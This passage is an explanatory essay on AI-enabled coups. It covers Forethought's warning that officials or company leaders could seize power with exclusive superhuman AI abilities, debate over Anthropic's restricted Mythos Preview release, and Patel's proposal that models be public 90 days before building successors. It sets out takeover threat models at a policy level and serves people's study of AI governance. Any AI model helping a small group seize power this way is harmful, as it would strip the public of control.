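Some writers would rather prevent a large gap than rely on older models to protect people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, warns that officials or company leaders could seize power by using superhuman abilities in weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking that only they can access. A summary of the same work, *AI-enabled coups*, says the danger is greatest when one project is well ahead of the rest. Forethought advises developers to share capabilities with several independent parties.

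The difficulty is then choosing which parties to share with. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview a useful precedent because it helped important organisations prepare their defences. But the release also let a few private individuals decide who could prepare. Officials enforcing the Brussels Act had the same kind of power when they judged whose guarantee was good enough for them to be allowed a rifle.

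*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes an industry-wide rule that no company may use a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. Dario Amodei had suggested a waiting period without the public release. Under Patel's version, a company would gain less by holding back, because keeping a model secret would also delay the next one. A company could still keep a model secret indefinitely for other purposes, such as trading or hacking, and it would have to release models that its own staff might consider unsafe before using them to build successors. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since an inspector would need to know which models a company's researchers were using.
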